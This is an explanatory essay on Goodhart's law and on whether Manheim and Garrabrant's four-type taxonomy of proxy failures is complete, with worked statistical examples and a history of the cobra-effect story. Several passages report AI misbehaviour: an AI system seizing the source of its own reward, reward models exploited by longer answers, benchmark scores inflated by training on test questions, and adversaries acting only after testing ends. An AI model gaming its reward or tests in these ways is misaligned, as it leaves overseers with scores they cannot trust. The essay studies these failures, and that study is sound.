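# Taxonomies of Goodhart failures and whether they are complete

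## What is a Goodhart failure, and what should a classification of such failures do?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people or machines optimize it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark, about monetary policy, in 1975. People now apply the law to exam results, hospital waiting times, credit scores and the scores used to train AI systems. Measures fail in different ways when optimized, and several writers have tried to classify these failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) contains the best-known classification, which has four types. In regressional failures, selecting for high scores also selects for error, and in extremal failures, old patterns no longer hold at extreme values. Causal failures occur when an intervention changes the measure but not what it stands for,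 and adversarial failures occur when other parties exploit the measure. Whether four types are enough depends on what counts as a Goodhart failure and what the classification is for.

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the money supply to control inflation. Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a particular way of counting money) whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. Goodhart offered his law at a conference in Sydney that year as a throwaway line, with limited observation and no deeper analysis behind it. Keith Hoskin, writing on the history of accountability, gave the idea a broader form in 1996. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its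 familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities.

### Two wordings, two claims

Goodhart said in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." These are different claims, and either can be true where the other is false. However, McIntyre (2000) describes Strathern's version as a more succinct and more general restatement of Goodhart's, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) also treats it as a generalization.

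Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and national income. A central bank could count the money stock as accurately in 1976 as in 1970, but the link from money to income had broken. Strathern was talking about whether a measure remains useful. In her example, the more people come to expect a certain examination result, the less well the result distinguishes between candidates. If a school teaches so well that every pupil earns the top mark, the mark becomes useless for comparing pupils. Strathern's sentence then holds, even though the school has achieved exactly what everyone wanted.

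*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models the opposite case, where the regularity breaks and the measure stays useful. A statistician fits a prediction formula to honestly reported data and then publishes it. A credit score is a natural example. Future applicants know the formula and can inflate what they report. Suppose the score rises by β points for each unit of some input, and faking *a* units costs an applicant *ca*²/2. The applicant's net gain, β*a* − *ca*²/2, is largest when *a* = β/*c*, which makes the score too high by β²/*c*. If β is 2 and *c* is 4, every applicant fakes half a unit and every score is one point too high.

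The old formula's predictions are now wrong by the same amount for everybody, an error that Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias. The score still ranks applicants as before, and a lender who subtracts one point from each score gets the old accuracy back. The applicants still bear the cost of faking, though they gain nothing from it. This holds only if the cost of faking is the same for everyone. If the cost depends on how large the fake is relative to the true figure, people with larger true figures fake more, and the statistician also has to change the weights in the formula.

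Goodhart's wording is also more cautious than Strathern's. He said that regularities "tend to" collapse, while she said that a measure ceases to be good once it becomes a target. Taken literally, her sentence is too strong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a paper on how AI systems could cause catastrophes, points out that the mechanisms behind the law do not make every proxy harmful, and that optimizing harder does not always lower performance on the target. The outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

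### Goal, proxy, regulator and agent

The *goal*, G, is what a person or institution wants. The *proxy*, M, is the measure they optimize in its place. The *discrepancy* is M minus G. The *regulator* is the party that has the goal and chooses or rewards according to the proxy. An *agent* is any other party that acts in the system and may have goals of its own.

Manheim and Garrabrant formalize this with a system that can be in any of a set of states, where each state *s* has a goal value G(*s*) and a proxy value M(*s*). The regulator does not know enough about G(*s*) to act on it, so it acts on M(*s*). In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold *c* and allows only the states with M(*s*) ≥ *c*, as a university might admit every applicant with an exam mark of 80 or higher.

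Subtracting G from M makes sense only if both are on the same scale, and often they are not. Exam marks and scholarly ability, for example, have no common unit. One can convert the mark into a prediction of ability and then subtract, or skip the subtraction and ask only whether the proxy leads to good choices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* takes the second approach. The test there is how well the proxy guides choices among the available options, and numerical resemblance to the target is not enough.

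A positive correlation between a proxy and a goal does not guarantee that the option with the highest proxy value is the best one for the goal. Suppose five options have proxy values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and goal values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2. The correlation is about 0.55, which would be considered respectable in many fields. But a regulator who picks the option with the highest proxy value gets a goal value of 2, when the fourth option would have given 4.

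Who counts as the regulator depends on whose goal is at stake. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters pupils' marks. If the teacher wants to know what the pupils have learned, the teacher is the regulator and has spoiled their own measure. If an education ministry uses the marks to judge the school, the ministry is the regulator and the teacher is an agent, so the same act is classified as a different kind of failure.

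### Selection and intervention

A regulator can use a proxy in two ways. *Selection* means choosing among existing options by their proxy value, without changing how the options come about. *Intervention* means acting on the system to change the proxy's value.

Suppose a photographer wants pictures of rain and has live webcam images from a hundred towns. Counting umbrellas in the images is a good way to choose a town, but handing out umbrellas in a dry town would not make it rain. The proxy, the goal and the correlation between them are the same in both cases, and only the use of the proxy differs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, uses carrying an umbrella to bring on rain as its example of a causal failure.

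Causal modelling has a notation for this. P(G | M = *m*) is the probability of the goal among cases where the proxy happens to equal *m*. P(G | do(M = *m*)) is the probability of the goal after someone sets the proxy to *m*. Let M be a street full of umbrellas and G be rain. Then P(G | M) is close to one, while P(G | do(M)) is the town's ordinary chance of rain. Past data on umbrellas and rain will give a good estimate of P(G | M), but estimating P(G | do(M)) also requires some knowledge of what causes what.

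Manheim and Garrabrant build their classification on this distinction. Their regressional and extremal types need only selection, while their causal type needs intervention. In practice, regulators often do both with one rule. A university that admits applicants above a cutoff selects among this year's applicants. If it publishes the cutoff, it also changes how next year's applicants prepare, so whether the rule counts as selection depends on the time period considered.

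### What has to collapse?

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing a "collapse of the statistical relationship" between the optimizer's intended goal and the proxy used for it. They admit that this definition is a reconstruction. Nobody had formally defined the older terms, including Goodhart's law and the closely related Campbell's law, so Manheim and Garrabrant's categories do not match what the original writers discussed.

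The definition leaves open what a "statistical relationship" is, and two natural readings give different verdicts.

On one reading, the relationship that fails is the correlation between the measure and the target. Suppose an employer's test score equals each applicant's ability plus an independent random error, and that ability and error are normally distributed with the same spread. The correlation between score and ability is about 0.71 across all applicants, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers. On this reading, selecting the top scorers has weakened the relationship, because the score is much less useful for telling them apart.

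On the other reading, the relationship is the rule that predicts the goal from the proxy, and that rule does not change in this example. Expected ability is half as far above average as the score at every level, so an applicant who scores ten points above average has an expected ability five points above average, and one who scores thirty above has an expected ability fifteen above. An employer who knows the rule will not, on average, overestimate high scorers.

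Hennessy and Goodhart's credit score example shows the reverse pattern. When every applicant adds one point, the correlation between score and outcome does not change, but the prediction rule is off by a point. A definition based only on correlation would therefore exclude an example Goodhart himself co-wrote, and one based only on the prediction rule would exclude the employer case, which is the standard example of one of the four types.

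It makes sense to define a *Goodhart failure* broadly, as a case where optimizing a proxy weakens or destroys its relationship to the goal, whether the damage is to the correlation or to the rule. This definition excludes measures that never had anything to do with the goal, because they have no relationship to lose. It also excludes relationships lost for reasons other than optimization, such as when a thermometer breaks because someone drops it.

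A Goodhart failure also need not harm the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skill, which is likely to make their scores on two different tests correlate less. This weaker correlation means that trying to raise the same measure further may achieve little or backfire, but, as they say, the overall outcome is not necessarily worse than it would have been without the training.

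### Five ways to sort the same failure

Goodhart failures can be classified in many ways, as benchmarks for AI systems show. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* lists several ways in which a benchmark score can fail to reflect the ability it is meant to measure. Developers may train on public data that contain the test questions, report results selectively, or tune a model to the tastes of the people who rate it.

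One can classify that failure by its *mechanism*, meaning whatever broke the link between the score and general ability. Training on the questions raised the score by a means other than improving general ability. Manheim and Garrabrant's four types are an attempt to list such mechanisms.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts failures by *severity*, or how much they harm the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a weak regime, in which further optimization of the proxy becomes useless, and a strong one, in which it lowers the expected value of the goal. The leak might have only made the developer's score inaccurate, or it might also have led the developer to release the worse of two models.

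A third basis is the developer's *mistake*, which was to treat the test questions as a fair sample of questions that were new to the model. A fourth is the *observed behaviour*, here a high score on the old questions and a lower one on new questions of equal difficulty. An outsider can record this without a theory of why it happened. A fifth is *who acts*. The developer may have put the questions into the training data on purpose, or a third party may have posted them online and the developer's software may have collected them without anyone noticing.

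The same failure can be placed in each of these groupings. A leak, for example, can be harmless or damaging, and either kind can be deliberate or accidental. Two classifications compete only where they sort failures by the same property, so a classification by severity is not a rival to the four mechanisms. Similarly, a doctor who grades fractures as mild or serious does not disagree with one who sorts them by bone.

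### Four tests of a classification

For any list of types of Goodhart failure, it is reasonable to ask whether each case fits only one type, whether every case fits some type, whether different people sort the cases the same way, and whether a case's type suggests a remedy.

*Exclusivity* fails harmlessly when two types of failure occur in the same case, just as a patient may have two diseases at once. A school league table, for example, may suffer from both random error and cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant write that their types "often occur together". It would be more damaging if a single mechanism met the definitions of two types, because the definitions would not settle which label to use.

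Any list of types becomes *complete* if one adds a type called "other", but it is hard to make a list that is both complete and useful. Completeness also depends on the definition of a Goodhart failure, since a narrow enough definition excludes every awkward case. Manheim and Garrabrant never claimed that their list was complete, and they kept the phrase "(at least) four different mechanisms" from Garrabrant's earlier discussion. Demski and Garrabrant mention a possible gap themselves. They describe an AI system that takes control of the source of its own reward, suggest that this might be extremal or causal, and leave open whether it is a fifth type or "something all its own".

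Testing *agreement* requires at least two people to sort the same cases without consulting each other, so it is the only test that can't be settled by argument. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If both people use four types equally often, they would be expected to agree on 25% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

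A regulator has most reason to care about the test of *remedy*. A type passes if knowing it changes what a sensible regulator would do next. Demski and Garrabrant, for instance, suggest a statistical correction for random error in the chosen options, and deliberately milder optimization for problems caused by extreme values. If the advice were "find a better measure" for every type, knowing the type wouldn't help a regulator decide what to do.

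A classification can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, sorting failures by whether the goal went down is exclusive and complete by construction. But the regulator used a proxy because the goal was hard to observe, so two people may well disagree about whether it went down, and they would not know what to fix even if they had the right answer.

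## What are the four types, and how does each break a proxy?

Scott Garrabrant proposed the four types in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a post on the forum LessWrong that gives a small mathematical model for each. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant kept the names, divided three of the types into subtypes, and added causal diagrams.

The post illustrates every type with basketball. Tall people tend to be better at the game, so a scout who can't watch every player might judge them by height. Basketball ability is the goal, G, and height is the proxy, M. Garrabrant reverses these roles for the causal type.

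### Regressional Goodhart

In the regressional model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise N, which is normally distributed and independent of G. An option can have a high M because its G is high or because its N is high, and the options with the highest M usually have both. A regulator who selects for high M therefore also selects for high N, and G comes out lower than M suggests.

Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, shows how to work out how much lower. Suppose that G is also normal, and measure G and N from their averages, so that both average zero. The best prediction of G from M is then some fixed fraction of M, call it βM. To find β, calculate the average of G × M in two ways:

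- Since M = G + N, the product is G² + GN. The average of G² is the variance of G, and the average of GN is zero because G and N are independent. The total is Var(G).
- Among options with the same M, the goal averages βM, so the product averages βM². Across all options, M² averages Var(G) + Var(N). The total is β × (Var(G) + Var(N)).

The two totals must be equal, which gives

β = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)), and so E[G | M = *m*] = *m* × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)).

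If the goal and the noise have equal variances, β is one half, as it was for the employer's test scores. An option with a proxy value of 3 then has an expected goal value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is expected noise. If the noise has nine times the variance of the goal, β is 0.1 and the same option has an expected goal value of 0.3.

The formula gives an average, and individual options scatter around it. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works out the scatter for the case where both variances are 1. Measuring M reduces the variance of G from 1 to 1/2, whatever value M takes. An option with M = 3 therefore has a goal value of 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The average overestimate, however, grows with M, from 0.5 when M = 1 to 1.5 when M = 3.

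Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, consider a case where selection picks up only noise. Three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates each with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes the estimate can expect to be disappointed by 0.85, even though each estimate is unbiased. Var(G) is zero here, so the formula gives a β of zero and the regulator should ignore the scores.

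Apart from such cases, a proxy remains useful for choosing options despite regressional failure. If the noise is the same for every option, a higher M always means a higher expected G, so the option with the top score is still the best pick. Garrabrant calls this type by far the most benign of the four.

The top score can be the wrong pick if some measurements are noisier than others. Neyman imagines an official who runs trials of two thousand health treatments. True quality has a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the rest. All the best raw results come from the noisier half, but a result of 10 from a noisy trial predicts a quality of 1, while a result of 3 from a precise trial predicts 1.5. Once the official multiplies each result by the right β for its trial, the ten most promising treatments almost certainly all come from the precise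 trials.

The top score can also mislead when the noise isn't normally distributed. Demski and Garrabrant describe a goal with a variance of 1 and a proxy that is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds. A goal value beyond 5 in either direction is so unlikely that the proxy's sign shows whether it is too high or too low. An option with M = 9.5 almost certainly has G = −0.5, and one with M = −8.5 almost certainly has G = 1.5, so the regulator should choose the second option despite its much lower score.

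The proxy overestimates the goal when the noise is in the proxy. If the noise is in the goal instead, so that G = M + N with N independent of M, the expected goal for a given M is M, with no discount needed. Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure is therefore too strong if it means that the proxy always overestimates the goal. In Neyman's scatter plot, predicting a treatment's quality from its trial result requires halving the result, but predicting the result from the quality requires no correction.

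Garrabrant separately describes a weaker effect that remains in both directions, where the best options by proxy are usually not the best by goal. When goal and noise have equal variances, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71. The top 1% by proxy then average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on the goal, compared with about 2.7 for the top 1% by goal.

This version fits basketball better, because height is not a measurement of ability. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the best player was only 6′3″ (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, puts the average height in the NBA, the main American professional league, at about 6′7″ (2.01 m). Many thousands of American men taller than that do not play in the league. Height helps, but so do coordination, training and much else, and a scout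 who selects on height alone leaves those to chance.

When the proxy and the goal have no common unit, the formula simplifies to the expected goal equals the correlation times the proxy, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. Lewis mistakenly wrote that if a predictor explains half the variance in an outcome, someone four standard deviations above average on the predictor should be two above average on the outcome. A comment on Neyman's post points out that explaining half the variance means a correlation of 0.71, so the right answer is about 2.8. Halving is correct only when the proxy is in the same units as the goal.

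### Extremal Goodhart

In an extremal failure, the relationship between proxy and goal held in the ordinary cases the regulator observed, but selecting for very high proxy values leads to cases of a different kind. Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional failures to interpolation (predicting within the range of one's data) and extremal failures to extrapolation (predicting outside it). The problem may not show up under weak selection. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways an extremal failure can happen.

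The first is *model insufficiency*, in which one relationship holds everywhere but the regulator has only a simplified version of it. The regulator may have had too little data to show the full relationship or preferred a simpler measure.

For example, suppose a wine grower chooses among existing sites by summer temperature. Let *t* be the number of degrees above 15 °C, and let the quality of the wine be G = *t* − 0.05*t*². The grower has seen only sites where *t* is between 0 and 2. The squared term subtracts at most 0.2 there, so the grower ignores it and uses the proxy M = *t*. At *t* = 2 the proxy is 2 and the goal is 1.8. At *t* = 10 the proxy is 10 and the goal is 5, its maximum. At *t* = 20 the proxy is 20 and the goal is 0. Machine learning has the same problem when someone fits a straight line or a simple curve to data in which the more complicated terms happen to be small.

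The second is *change in regime*, where the regulator may have learned exactly the right relationship for the observed region, but a different one holds elsewhere. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, G = M + *x* when the proxy is at or below some value *a*, and G = M + *y* when it is above *a*. The regulator can't learn *y* from data below *a*, however much it collects.

Their first example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limit. Suppose an insurer uses the readings to predict storm damage. Below the limit, readings and damage rise together. Near the limit, a strong storm and a catastrophic one may give similar readings, so that relationship no longer holds. The proxy here makes the damage look smaller than it is, whereas a regressional failure makes high scores look better than they are. In their second example, the instrument works perfectly,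 but wind speed depends on height differently within the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, than above it.

It isn't always clear which subtype a case belongs to, as with the human taste for sugar, an example from Garrabrant's post. Sugar was correlated with nutrition and survival when it was scarce, but people who can now get as much as they like eat enough to harm their health. This is model insufficiency if large amounts of sugar would always have been harmful and our ancestors just never had them, but a change in regime if something about modern life changed sugar's effect. Mathematically, a rule that switches at *a* can also be described as a single relationship that the regulator knows only part of.

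Garrabrant also gives an abstract example in which the goal first rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. A proxy M and a goal G are normally distributed and correlated, but only combinations where M² + G² is less than *r*² are possible. These combinations form a disc of radius *r*. Selection consists of sampling a number of options from the disc and taking the one with the highest M. With few samples, the option chosen tends to have a high G as well, because the two are correlated. With very many samples, the option chosen lies close to the edge of the disc at M = *r*, where G must be close to zero because M² alone is almost *r*².

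The table below shows approximate averages for a correlation of 0.8, standard deviations of 1 and a radius of 3. The last column shows what would happen without the boundary.

| Options sampled | Highest M | G of that option | G without the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A regulator who looks at a hundred options does better than one who looks at ten, and has no reason to suspect that looking at a million would be worse than either. The correlation across all possible options is still well above 0.7, because options near M = 3 are too rare to affect it. Garrabrant makes the general point that very high proxy values can coincide with low goal values without breaking the overall correlation.

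The last column shows only a regressional effect. M still overstates G, but G keeps rising. Garrabrant uses this contrast to separate regressional from extremal failures, since a correlated normal distribution produces only regressional ones.

Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″ (2.72 m), would have struggled to play basketball at all, because he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Yet a straight line fitted to the heights and abilities of ordinary players would predict that he was superb. His case looks like a change in regime, because his height came from a pituitary disorder that also brought disabilities, not from the usual causes of tallness. A scout who picks a seven-footer of middling talent makes a different mistake, relying too heavily on height where it is still a rough guide to ability.

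### Causal Goodhart

A causal failure requires an intervention, not just selection. In Garrabrant's version, the regulator observes that the proxy and the goal are correlated and acts to raise the proxy, but does so without changing anything that raises the goal. He writes that most people who say "correlation does not imply causation" are warning that a proposed policy may fail in this way.

In Garrabrant's basketball example, a person who wants to be taller notices that good players tend to be tall and starts practising basketball. The goal is now height, and the proxy is skill at the game. Practice raises skill without adding any height. Garrabrant has to swap the roles because height helps players, so natural growth could well improve someone's game. Keeping height as the proxy and skill as the goal would require an artificial way of adding height, such as platform shoes, which would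 raise every player's measured height and probably make them all worse.

Most of Garrabrant's examples are slightly silly in this way, such as eating caviar to become rich. He admits that people often avoid simple causal errors, and in 2017 he could not think of a good example from AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) contains one. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model (a model trained to predict human judgements) may learn to favour length. Optimizing its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

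Manheim and Garrabrant diagram three kinds of causal failure, which differ in where the regulator intervenes. In the diagrams, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and X stands for a third variable.

In *shared cause intervention*, X causes both the goal G and the proxy M, and the regulator sets X. Suppose G and M each equal X plus an independent error, and X and both errors have a variance of 1. The correlation between G and M is then 0.5. If the regulator sets X to 3 for everyone, both G and M average 3. But X no longer varies, so G and M vary only through their independent errors, and the correlation drops to zero. The teacher who trains general test-taking skill, described in the previous section, is a milder case.

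In *intermediary intervention*, the goal affects X, and X affects the proxy. The regulator sets X directly, so the proxy no longer depends on the goal. In a car, for example, the engine's condition determines a sensor's voltage, which determines the dashboard reading. A mechanic who wires the sensor to give a constant healthy voltage gets a perfect reading without improving the engine.

In *metric manipulation*, the regulator sets the proxy directly, as the mechanic would by gluing down the needle on the dashboard. It doesn't matter how the goal and the proxy were connected before. The teacher in the previous section who alters pupils' marks is another example, though the marks as a whole remain partly useful if only some are changed. A less blatant example, from *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), is measuring class attendance. This may bring in students who would otherwise have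 stayed away, but nothing is gained if they sleep through or disrupt the lesson.

Shared cause intervention is unusual because it can raise the goal as much as the proxy. It counts as a Goodhart failure only because it weakens the relationship between the two. Once the shared cause is at its maximum, further selection on the proxy achieves nothing. It also falls outside Garrabrant's original description of the causal type, in which the intervention bypasses the goal.

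In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a developer uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Windmills slow the wind, so if the developer builds many in one windy area, the wind there may drop so much that the model's figures are no longer accurate. The figures could have been accurate beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore say that a causal failure doesn't require an incorrect understanding of the relationships involved.

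*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (Manheim, 2018) nevertheless calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding." The two statements are compatible if they refer to different things. The developer can know exactly how wind speed and energy are related in an empty landscape and still fail to foresee how the windmills will change the wind. A developer who foresaw this would build fewer windmills or spread them out.

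### Causal mistakes that do not count as causal Goodhart

A regulator can be wrong about what causes what without committing a causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three cases in which the regulator only selects, using a mistaken causal diagram, and the result is a regressional or extremal failure.

With an *ignored shared cause*, the regulator believes that the proxy and the goal are directly connected, or linked in a chain, when X causes both. This mistake does no harm as long as X varies. Suppose general ability determines pupils' results in both mathematics and history, and the results have nothing else in common. Choosing the pupils with the best mathematics marks will also yield good historians if the group is mixed, but average ones if all the pupils have the same general ability. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this resembles an extremal failure, since the regulator has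 moved to a region where a different relationship holds.

With an *ignored intermediary*, the regulator believes that the goal affects the proxy directly, but the effect passes through an intermediate variable X and picks up additional noise. If the goal and the known noise each have a variance of 1, the regulator uses the regressional formula and multiplies the proxy by one half to estimate the goal. If the step through X adds more noise with a variance of 1, the correct multiplier is one third. For a proxy value of 3, the regulator then expects a goal value of 1.5, when the correct expected value is 1.

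Chains of correlations are even less reliable if the links are not causal. Manheim (2020) observes that taller people and more coordinated people are both better at basketball, but that taller people tend, other things equal, to be less coordinated. A scout who used height as evidence of basketball ability, and basketball ability as evidence of coordination, would wrongly conclude that taller people tend to be more coordinated.

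With an *ignored additional cause*, something other than the goal also affects the proxy, or something other than the proxy also affects the goal. School grades are an example of the first. In the same paper, Manheim notes that a student who takes easier classes will get higher grades, other things equal. Colleges that select for high grades may therefore end up with students who care more about grades than about learning, even if the admission rule changes no student's behaviour.

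The kind of failure depends on the ignored cause. If it varies in the same way as the error the regulator already expected, it just adds noise and makes the regressional effect worse. If it has a different distribution, the regulator's model is insufficient, and if its effect is nonlinear, there may be a change in regime. Both of these are extremal failures.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* contrasts these mistakes with an action that changes the system. In Manheim's example, a regulator who wants to protect crops kills the birds that eat them, believing that this just removes one cause of damage. But the birds also eat insects that attack the crops, so the insects multiply. Farmers who used the number of birds to choose among existing fields might have chosen badly, but they would not have caused the insects to multiply. Manheim considers this kind of failure more worrying than the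 regressional and extremal kinds, because caution in optimizing does less to prevent it.

### Adversarial Goodhart

In an adversarial failure, another agent with different goals exploits the regulator's use of the proxy. In Garrabrant's model, the agent's goal conflicts with the regulator's because both depend on the same limited resources. Once the agent knows that the regulator will favour high values of M, it has a reason to make those values coincide with its own goal, and they then stop coinciding with the regulator's.

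A basketball scout wants to give a professional team's limited places to the best players, while each player wants a place for himself. Since scouts look for height, an aspiring player may lie about his, which raises his listed height without improving his ability.

The players' lies distort the list just as the platform shoes distorted the team's measurements, but the coach bought the shoes himself, while the players lied because they knew the scout would read the list. If every player added an inch, the ranking would stay the same, just as it does when all applicants inflate their credit scores equally. But a player who is an inch short of what scouts look for has more to gain from lying than one who is clearly tall enough, so false entries will tend to cluster around the scout's cutoff, where they do the most damage to the selection. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial type further,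 partly by whether the regulator's incentives gave the agent its motive.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimization gets stronger, regressional failures tend to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. They offer this order as a rough guide and warn that dealing with some types doesn't mean the others are under control. The order makes most sense for regressional and extremal failures, because noise affects even mild selection, while a distant boundary matters only when a regulator gets near it. Demski and Garrabrant also note that adversaries may wait until testing is over to manipulate a proxy. But causal and adversarial failures can also occur under weak optimization. For example, even a little basketball practice fails to make a player taller, and a player can lie about his height the first time he is asked.

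## Is adversarial Goodhart one thing or several?

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures, such as the basketball player's lie to the scout about his height, by the source of the agent's motive. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent has goals of its own that the regulator does not know about or does not take seriously enough. In a *cobra effect*, the regulator rewards the agent for raising the proxy, and the agent earns the reward in a way that does not serve the regulator's goal. The player's lie could go in either group. He wanted a place on the team before he met the scout, but lying helps him only because the scout rewards height.

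Later work makes adversarial Goodhart seem even less like a single type of failure. Manheim has described failures among several agents when none is trying to exploit another. Economists and computer scientists have studied agents who respond to a rule just as the regulator hoped. Agents can differ in whether they are hostile, whether the regulator gave them their motive, and whether their response also advances the goal, and these differences can occur in almost any combination.

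### Campbell's law

Manheim and Garrabrant's main model of adversarial misalignment is named after the social scientist Donald Campbell. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts the processes it is supposed to monitor.

In the model, the regulator's proxy is M = G + X, where X is an error. An agent with a different goal, H, sees which proxy the regulator has chosen and selects options for which H × X is large. Suppose a recruitment agency draws up a shortlist from a large pool, and an employer hires the people on it with the best test scores. G is ability, X is the error in the score, and H is the candidate's loyalty to the agency, measured relative to the average. The three variables are unrelated. The agency has met the candidates, so it knows whose scores overstate their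 ability.

A product is large when both factors are large and have the same sign. The shortlist therefore contains loyal candidates with flattering scores and disloyal candidates with unflattering ones, and its average loyalty is no higher than the pool's. Hiring the top scorers excludes most of the disloyal candidates and leaves the employer with staff who are loyal to the agency and less able than their scores suggest.

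The agency's metric would be useless to it without the employer. If X averages zero, the correlation between H and H × X across the whole pool is zero. (Manheim and Garrabrant don't state this condition, but it is necessary.) Suppose that G, X and H are all normal with a standard deviation of 1. Among the top 10% of the pool by test score, X averages about 1.24, which is an ordinary regressional failure. The agency exploits this failure, because when X is mostly positive, H × X rises with H, and the correlation between them is about 0.85.

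Campbell's sentence covers more than this model, in which the agency only selects and no candidate changes. Campbell also had in mind changes to the process that the indicator monitors, as when a school drops music lessons to make time for test practice. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that the agent could alter causes instead of selecting, but doubt that the difference matters much here.

### Cobra effects, and whether anyone bred cobras

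In a cobra effect, the regulator adds a high value of the proxy M to the agent's existing goal, usually by paying for it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect *normal* if the agent intervenes, typically by finding a cause of the proxy that the regulator overlooked, and *non-causal* if the agent only selects. A surgeon whose pay depends on patients' survival could produce a normal cobra effect by falsifying records, or a non-causal one by accepting only patients who are already likely to survive.

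The name comes from a story about colonial Delhi, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the breeders released their snakes when the authorities cancelled the reward. Le Breton's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024) traces the term to a 2001 book by the German economist Horst Siebert and finds little evidence for the story. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls it apocryphal, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves refer to a "supposed situation".

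The most detailed check is Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. The society is an Indian conservation group that wants people to stop using the term, but it quotes dated records that others can look up, which concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal, not Delhi. In 1872 Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake. The monthly count rose from 74 in March 1872 to 425,057 in March 1873, and that May the government halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. In September a newspaper reported that some people had allegedly bred cobras for the money, but it doubted that they needed to, since the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited.

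In 1877 the Bombay government opposed higher rewards, arguing that they would encourage breeding, but it cited no cases. Ten years later it consulted naturalists, who called breeding for the reward "highly improbable" and knew of no cobra that had bred in captivity. They thought the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched, in case the young were venomous. The society found no contemporary documentation of a breeding operation and no record of a prosecution.

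The rumour is almost as old as the Madras reward, but the breeding probably never happened. Egg collecting may have been a mild version of the same problem, if the government was paying for hatchlings that would mostly have died anyway.

### Failures without an opponent

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists five ways several agents can fail, with or without a regulator above them. Each agent has its own goal and its own proxy, and it fails when its behaviour makes its own outcome worse because of what other agents do. Two of the five failures can happen without a hostile party.

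The first is *accidental steering*, in which agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. In Manheim's group over-optimization model, the goal equals the proxy up to a limit *a*. Beyond the limit, the goal equals *a* minus the proxy. No agent can pass the limit alone, but all of them together can.

Suppose three gardeners water the same flower bed without knowing about each other. The proxy is the amount of water, the goal is the health of the plants, and the roots rot above a limit of 10 litres. Each gardener adds 4 litres. With one gardener, the proxy and the goal are both 4. With two, they are both 8. With three, the proxy is 12 and the goal is 10 − 12, or −2, because the formula makes the goal drop from about 10 to below zero as soon as the water passes the limit. If the goal instead fell after 10 as fast as it had risen, it would be 8 with three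 gardeners, the same as with two, so the third would waste water but do no net harm.

Each gardener could have experimented for years and found that more water always helped. Of the four types, this is an extremal failure caused by a regime change, but no gardener could have reached the extreme region alone. In Manheim's second model, each agent sees only its own contribution, so even a gardener who knows about the 10-litre limit can't tell that the bed has passed it. His example is fishing, where each group watches its local stock while the total catch across regions approaches a level at which the whole population collapses. Very simple agents can also produce runaway effects, as when two pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, set the price of an ordinary biology book at tens of millions of dollars.

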